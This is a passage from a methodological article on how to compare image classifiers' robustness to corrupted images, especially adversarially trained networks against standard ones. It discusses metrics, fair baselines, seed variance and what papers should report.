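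These results are weaker evidence that adversarial training caused the harm, because Mu and Gilmer took the networks from different sources, and the standard network has a different architecture from all the others. Rusak and colleagues also found that adversarially trained networks did worse on these digits, so a difference in architecture is less likely to be the whole explanation.

### The verdicts side by side

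The table below lists the main comparisons. When both networks in a comparison had adversarial training, $r$ describes the one with lower clean accuracy, relative to the other.

| Comparison | Better by corruption accuracy | $r$ | Measures that reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kireev and colleagues, CIFAR-10: standard or $\ell_\infty$ 1/255 | Adversarial | Below 0 | None |
| Kireev and colleagues, CIFAR-10: standard or $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | Standard | About 0.07 | Retention, drop, error ratio |
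| Kireev and colleagues, ImageNet-100: standard or $\ell_2$ | Adversarial, by 0.9 points | Below 0 | None |
| Kireev and colleagues, ImageNet-100: standard or Fast PAT | Standard | 0.15 | Retention, drop, error ratio |
| Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues, CIFAR-10: Adv-DPNP or plain adversarial training | Adv-DPNP | 0.67 | Retention, drop, error ratio |
| Rusak and colleagues, ImageNet: standard or adversarial ResNet-50 | Standard | 0.65 | Drop, error ratio |
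| Amerehi and Healy, ImageNet: extended labels or plain adversarial training | Extended labels | 0.91 | Drop, error ratio |
| Amerehi and Healy, ImageNet: standard or adversarial | Standard | 1.18 | Error ratio |
| Rusak and colleagues, ImageNet: standard or adversarial noise training | Adversarial noise | Equal clean accuracy | None |
| Croce and colleagues, CIFAR-10: standard or robust networks with higher corruption accuracy | Robust | Below 0 | None |
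| Mu and Gilmer, digits: standard or three adversarial networks | Standard | 14 to 37 | None |

Whenever the choice of measure reverses the verdict, the reversal favours a network that is less accurate on both clean and corrupted images. No measure in the table makes adversarial training look harmful where it raised corruption accuracy. That could happen only if adversarial training also raised clean accuracy, which is rare. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with matched standard models, and only two of the robust models had higher clean accuracy.

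In every comparison with a standard network where the choice of measure reversed the verdict, adversarial training had lowered clean accuracy by about 11 to 16 points. Where the loss was under two points, as with Kireev and colleagues' small perturbation budgets and Mu and Gilmer's digits, every measure gave the same verdict. Rusak and colleagues found that adversarial training did harm on ImageNet, while Ford and colleagues found a benefit on CIFAR-10. The choice of measure cannot explain this disagreement, because both studies used corruption accuracy, but their networks, images and training differed.

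## Which comparisons are fair

Croce and colleagues list an adversarially trained Wide-ResNet-50-2 with 68.5% clean accuracy and 34.6% corruption accuracy on ImageNet. Adversarial training looks harmful or helpful here depending on which standard network it is compared with:

| Standard network | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Adversarial minus standard, clean | Adversarial minus standard, corrupted |
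|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 78.3 | about 43 | −9.8 | about −9 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.5 | 38.1 | −8.1 | −3.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.2 | 32.9 | −0.7 | +1.7 |
| VGG-11 | 69.0 | 26.2 | −0.5 | +8.4 |

The figures for the standard Wide-ResNet and ResNet-18 come from *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), and those for VGG-11 come from Hendrycks and Dietterich. The Wide-ResNet's corruption accuracy is an estimate based on its mCE. Results for the same ResNet-50 differ by about a point between studies, so gaps of that size are weak evidence of a real difference.

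The adversarially trained network does far worse on corrupted images than a standard network of the same design, but better than standard networks with about the same clean accuracy. Both comparisons can be fair, but the first measures the total effect of adversarial training, while the second accounts for the lost clean accuracy.

### Which model to deploy

Someone choosing a model needs to know how often it will be right on the images it will meet. If a share $p$ of those images is corrupted, and $a_c$ averages over corruption types in the proportions the camera meets them, the expected accuracy is:

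$$(1-p)\,a_{\text{clean}}+p\,a_c$$

The standard Wide-ResNet is better on both clean and corrupted images, so it wins for every value of $p$.

Small accuracy losses on benchmark corruptions do not reliably predict small losses under unforeseen conditions, so a model whose accuracy barely drops on the benchmark is not necessarily the safer choice. Taori and colleagues found only a weak link between effective robustness on corruptions and on newly collected photographs. A steadier model also has to make up for its lower clean accuracy. An operator worried about unforeseen conditions can test the candidates on a wider range of conditions, including recordings of past failures, and compare their errors there.

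### Whether a method helped a given model

The fair comparison here is with the same model trained without the method. Taori and colleagues call the difference in corruption accuracy between the two relative robustness. For the Wide-ResNet it is about −9 points, so adversarial training made the model less accurate on corrupted images.

Fair comparison is difficult mainly because a method can raise corruption accuracy just by producing a better classifier. Yang and colleagues' training method, Suppress and Diversify (S&D), lowered the mCE of a VGG-19 from 81.6% to 79.7%, a fall of 1.9 points. It also raised clean accuracy by two points, which would lower mCE by about 2.6 points if the drop from clean to corrupted accuracy stayed the same. The network therefore became more accurate on corrupted images without becoming less sensitive to corruption.

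The extra correct labels still benefit users. Reporting the change in clean accuracy as well is enough to stop readers from attributing the whole gain to robustness.

### Whether a method changed the response to corruption

A researcher can separate the response to corruption from general accuracy by comparing the adversarially trained model with standard models that have the same clean accuracy. In the table, those models are ResNet-18 and VGG-11.

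A serious objection to this comparison is that clean accuracy is a result of adversarial training, not a background condition like the choice of dataset. No network differs from the adversarially trained one only in having lost its accuracy for some neutral reason. Every weaker standard network differs in other ways too, which is why the adversarially trained network's advantage is 1.7 points over ResNet-18 and 8.4 over VGG-11.

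This rules out a single exact figure for the effect, but the comparison can still be informative. If an adversarially trained network beats several standard networks, each weaker for an unrelated reason, lost accuracy is unlikely to explain the result. If it beats only some of them, lost accuracy could still be the explanation. When there is no close match, effective robustness is the next best choice, because the accuracy drop, retention and the error ratio only assume how a weaker standard model would behave.

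### Matching clean accuracy

Laugros and colleagues compared retention only between networks that happened to have similar clean accuracy. A researcher can also create a match by training standard models of various strengths, choosing those with clean accuracy just above and just below the adversarially trained model's, and interpolating between their errors on each corruption. The match must be close because, near ResNet-50's accuracy, a half-point difference in clean accuracy goes with a difference of about one point on corrupted images.

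Miller and colleagues found that the three common ways to weaken the standard model all keep networks on the trend line for fog, but each also changes something besides accuracy.

A researcher can lower a model's clean accuracy by training it on less data. Using a random part of the dataset keeps the architecture and training method the same, but the network sees less variety and takes fewer training steps unless the researcher adds more passes through the data. The researcher can also remove whole classes. Taori and colleagues cut ImageNet to 500, 250 and 125 classes, which lowered accuracy without changing effective robustness on new photographs, but they did not repeat the test on corruptions.

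The comparison describes adversarial training on the full dataset only, because its effect can differ when data is scarce, as Tsipras and colleagues found.

Using a **smaller network** keeps the data the same but reduces capacity, and often changes the design too. ResNet-18 and VGG-11 differ by 6.7 points on corrupted images, so a narrower or shallower version of the same design is a better control than a network from another family.

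**An earlier checkpoint** is a copy of the network saved during training. Using one requires no extra training and keeps the data and architecture the same, but the network has not finished learning.

*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, August 2026) gives a further reason for caution. It compares a ResNet-18's internal features for clean images and corrupted copies throughout training. In the layers nearest the input, the two sets of features were most similar early in training and then became less similar, especially under severe corruption. This did not happen in the deeper layers.

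They then froze the early layers of a ResNet-50 near the start of training and trained the rest as usual. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 42.5%. Resetting the early layers to a previous state partway through training, then changing them only slowly, raised it to 43.1%.

An early checkpoint may therefore have unusually stable early layers for a network of its accuracy, which would make it a demanding control. An adversarially trained model that does worse than the checkpoint may still be less sensitive to corruption than an ordinary weak network.

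The evidence for this is indirect, because the more accurate networks had fully trained deeper layers, which an early checkpoint lacks. In another test, networks with frozen early layers beat the standard network at every freezing start time from epoch 0 to epoch 40. At epoch 0 these layers have learned nothing, so part of the benefit may come from leaving them untrained rather than from what they learn early.

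Checkpoints are a worse choice when a network was pretrained on a larger dataset. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), such a network's effective robustness on ImageNetV2 fell to zero by the end of fine-tuning on ImageNet, so an earlier checkpoint would still have had robustness from the larger dataset.

On some tasks, no single way of controlling for clean accuracy is informative. Miller and colleagues trained networks to detect tumours in tissue images. Networks that scored 95% on images from the hospitals used in training scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital. Large differences remained even when they averaged each model's results over ten training runs.

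Miller and colleagues and Taori and colleagues used their weakened networks to test trend lines, not as controls for particular adversarially trained networks.

### Plotting clean against corruption accuracy

A plot with clean accuracy on one axis and corruption accuracy on the other makes it unnecessary to choose a single score. If one model is higher on both axes, it is the better one to deploy for any share of corrupted images. If a model loses accuracy on clean images and gains it on corrupted ones, it is better once the share of corrupted images exceeds:

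$$p^*=\frac{\text{clean loss}}{\text{clean loss}+\text{corruption gain}}$$

S&D is a good example because its developers tried many settings. Early in training, the method keeps a share of the filters in a network's first stage, choosing those that respond most similarly to an image and a distorted copy of it. It replaces the rest with flipped or shuffled versions of the filters it kept. The results below are for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

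| Share of filters kept | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.2 | 32.9 | 36.3 | 0.475 |
| 50% | 69.1 | 34.3 | 34.8 | 0.496 |
| 40% | 68.6 | 35.4 | 33.2 | 0.516 |
| 30% | 68.4 | 35.3 | 33.1 | 0.516 |
| 15% | 66.0 | 34.6 | 31.4 | 0.524 |
| 10% | 62.4 | 31.1 | 31.3 | 0.498 |
| 5% | 59.0 | 28.2 | 30.8 | 0.478 |

Keeping 40% of the filters gives higher clean and corrupted accuracy than keeping 30% or less. Yet the drop in accuracy is smallest when keeping 5%, which gives the least accurate network in the table, and retention is highest when keeping 15%. Only standard training, keeping 50% and keeping 40% are reasonable choices for deployment. By these figures, keeping 50% becomes better than standard training once 7% of images are corrupted, and keeping 40% becomes better than keeping 50% once about 31% are.

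The same kind of plot can compare two training methods. *Overfitting or Underfitting?* (2020) trained networks with several forms of adversarial training, each at nine perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 10/255, and plotted clean accuracy against robustness. Its own method did better than the others across the plot. If two methods' curves cross, neither is better in general.

A single public checkpoint doesn't show how much accuracy can vary within one kind of training. Croce and colleagues list three ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of paintings. Their corruption accuracies are 38.0%, 44.5% and 40.8%, against 38.1% for a standard ResNet-50, and their clean accuracies range from 60.2% to 77.4%. Depending on the checkpoint, a reader could conclude that this training leaves corruption accuracy unchanged or that it adds about six points.

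Another problem with public adversarially trained networks is that their developers usually chose much larger perturbation budgets than Kireev and colleagues found best for corruption robustness.

### Equal architecture, data and tuning

A comparison of training methods is easiest to interpret when nothing else differs. The adversarially trained Wide-ResNet has a retention of 0.51, slightly above the standard ResNet-50's 0.50 but below the roughly 0.55 of a standard Wide-ResNet. Adversarial training therefore appears to improve retention only when the reference is the smaller network. The choice of reference also affects the measured loss of clean accuracy. Bunzel found an average loss of 8.5 points on ImageNet with matched architectures, which grows to 17.9 points against the best standard model of any kind.

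Data augmentation can cause the same problem. *Suppress and Diversify* reports a gain of 7.1 points on ImageNet-C for a ResNet-50 that combines S&D with strong augmentation, but the baseline has no such augmentation. The combined model's accuracy, 46.3%, is close to what the paper's mCE for S&D with AugMix implies. Judging by its mCE, AugMix alone would reach about 42.6%, so about half the gain probably comes from the augmentation.

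Both accuracies must also describe the same system. The paper tests a combination that sends each image either to the original network or to the S&D network. Its main table lists this combination's clean accuracy next to the corruption errors of the S&D network alone, so the two figures together do not describe any system that was tested.

Equal tuning means trying a similar number of settings for each method and choosing among them by the same rule. Kireev and colleagues did this for AdvProp. After they varied the budget and the proportion of adversarial images, AdvProp was only 0.2 points better on corrupted images than plain adversarial training.

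*Learning Neural Network Subspaces* (2021) includes a comparison with unequal selection. It trains a continuous line of networks and compares the best of 11 networks on that line with a single standard network. If the 11 networks were independent and equally good, the best would score about 1.6 standard deviations above the average by luck alone. Networks on the same line resemble each other, so the actual advantage is probably smaller. The paper also reports a fairer comparison that uses only the midpoint of the line.

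This problem also arises outside corruption tests. *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding* (2026) studied methods that delete suspect examples from training data. Many of the differences between methods at their usual settings came from how much data each one deleted, although their rankings still differed somewhat when the amount deleted was matched.

### Uncertainty

Retraining a network with a different random seed changes its accuracy. S&D's developers trained their ResNet-18 with eight seeds. Clean accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 68.5%, but corruption accuracy ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. They describe this variation as minimal, but the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, larger than many published gains. For one of Kireev and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, the standard deviation between runs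 was only 0.2 points, so the variation measured in one study may not hold in another.

The limited number of test images adds a smaller error. With ImageNet's 50,000 images, the standard error of an accuracy near 70% is about 0.2 points. The 75 corrupted versions of each image all show the same object, so they do not make the sample 75 times as large.

The uncertainty in a trend line's position is easily confused with the scatter of models around it. Taori and colleagues drew a 95% confidence band around each line by refitting it to 1,000 random resamples of the standard models, so the band shows only how precisely the line is estimated. On corruptions, about 80 standard models scatter around the trend curve by 3 points. The curve's average position is uncertain by only about 0.3 points, but an ordinary model can easily be 4 or 5 points away from it. A model outside the confidence band may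 therefore not be unusual. To judge a single model, a researcher needs to know how widely standard models scatter, preferably ones with the same architecture.

### Two examples from 2026

*Suppress and Diversify* had to choose between ways of measuring how similarly a filter responds to clean and distorted images. The paper tried four measures on a ResNet-18:

| Similarity measure | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Retention |
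|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.2 | 32.9 | 36.3 | 0.475 |
| SVCCA | 69.6 | 33.2 | 36.4 | 0.477 |
| CKA | 68.6 | 34.8 | 33.8 | 0.507 |
| $\ell_2$ | 67.3 | 36.4 | 30.9 | 0.541 |
| $\ell_1$ | 67.4 | 36.8 | 30.6 | 0.546 |

The $\ell_1$ version gains 3.9 points on corrupted images and loses 1.8 on clean ones. It has the best corruption accuracy, drop and retention, but Yang and colleagues preferred CKA because it loses less clean accuracy. They published both accuracies for every version, so readers can decide which version suits their own needs.

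Taken at face value, the figures show that SVCCA has the highest expected accuracy when fewer than about 38% of images are corrupted, and $\ell_1$ has the highest above that. CKA is never the best, though it is almost level with both at about 38%. It would still suit someone who can't accept losing more than a point of clean accuracy.

The variation between seeds makes even this ranking doubtful. CKA is 2.0 points behind $\ell_1$ on corrupted images, but one of the eight runs with the default settings, which use CKA, beat $\ell_1$ on both clean and corrupted images. The improvement over standard training is more reliable, because all eight runs exceeded the standard network's 32.9%. However, the paper gives only one result for that network.

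*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* tests models that predict quantities such as air pollution and road traffic from sensor readings. Its main score divides a model's error under the worst of eight simulated faults by the model's error on clean data. The paper also reports both errors separately and compares each training method with the same forecaster trained without that method.

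On the traffic data, the ratio of error under faults to clean error makes two methods look harmful, but the raw errors show that only one of them made predictions under faults worse. Adversarial training lowered the average error on clean data and under the worst fault, but its ratio got worse because clean error fell by a larger percentage. RevIN, which rescales each series of readings, also lowered clean error and worsened the ratio, but it raised the error under faults.

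The benchmark uses the change in this ratio to control for clean error, but this works only if errors under faults normally rise and fall in proportion to clean error. Comparing forecasters with equal clean error would test that assumption. Comparing raw errors also requires care, because the worst fault can differ between two models.

The benchmark's tuning rules are a good model for image research. They allow up to 40 settings for each combination of dataset, forecaster and method, and only clean validation data for choosing among them. The benchmark also repeats training and tuning with three seeds, and adversarial training has the worse ratio on traffic data with all three.

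### What a paper should report

With the following figures, readers can calculate whichever measure suits their question:

- Clean accuracy, and corruption accuracy for each corruption type and severity, for the model and for the same model trained without the method.
- The same figures for any reference model, with the format of the corrupted images.
- Both accuracies at several settings of the method, with the number of settings tried and the data used to choose among them.
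- The mean and standard deviation of both accuracies over several seeds, for the standard model as well.
- Both accuracies for every standard model used as a matched control or to fit a trend line, with its architecture, training data and augmentation.
- A file with the model's answer to every clean and corrupted image, which is necessary for conditional accuracy.
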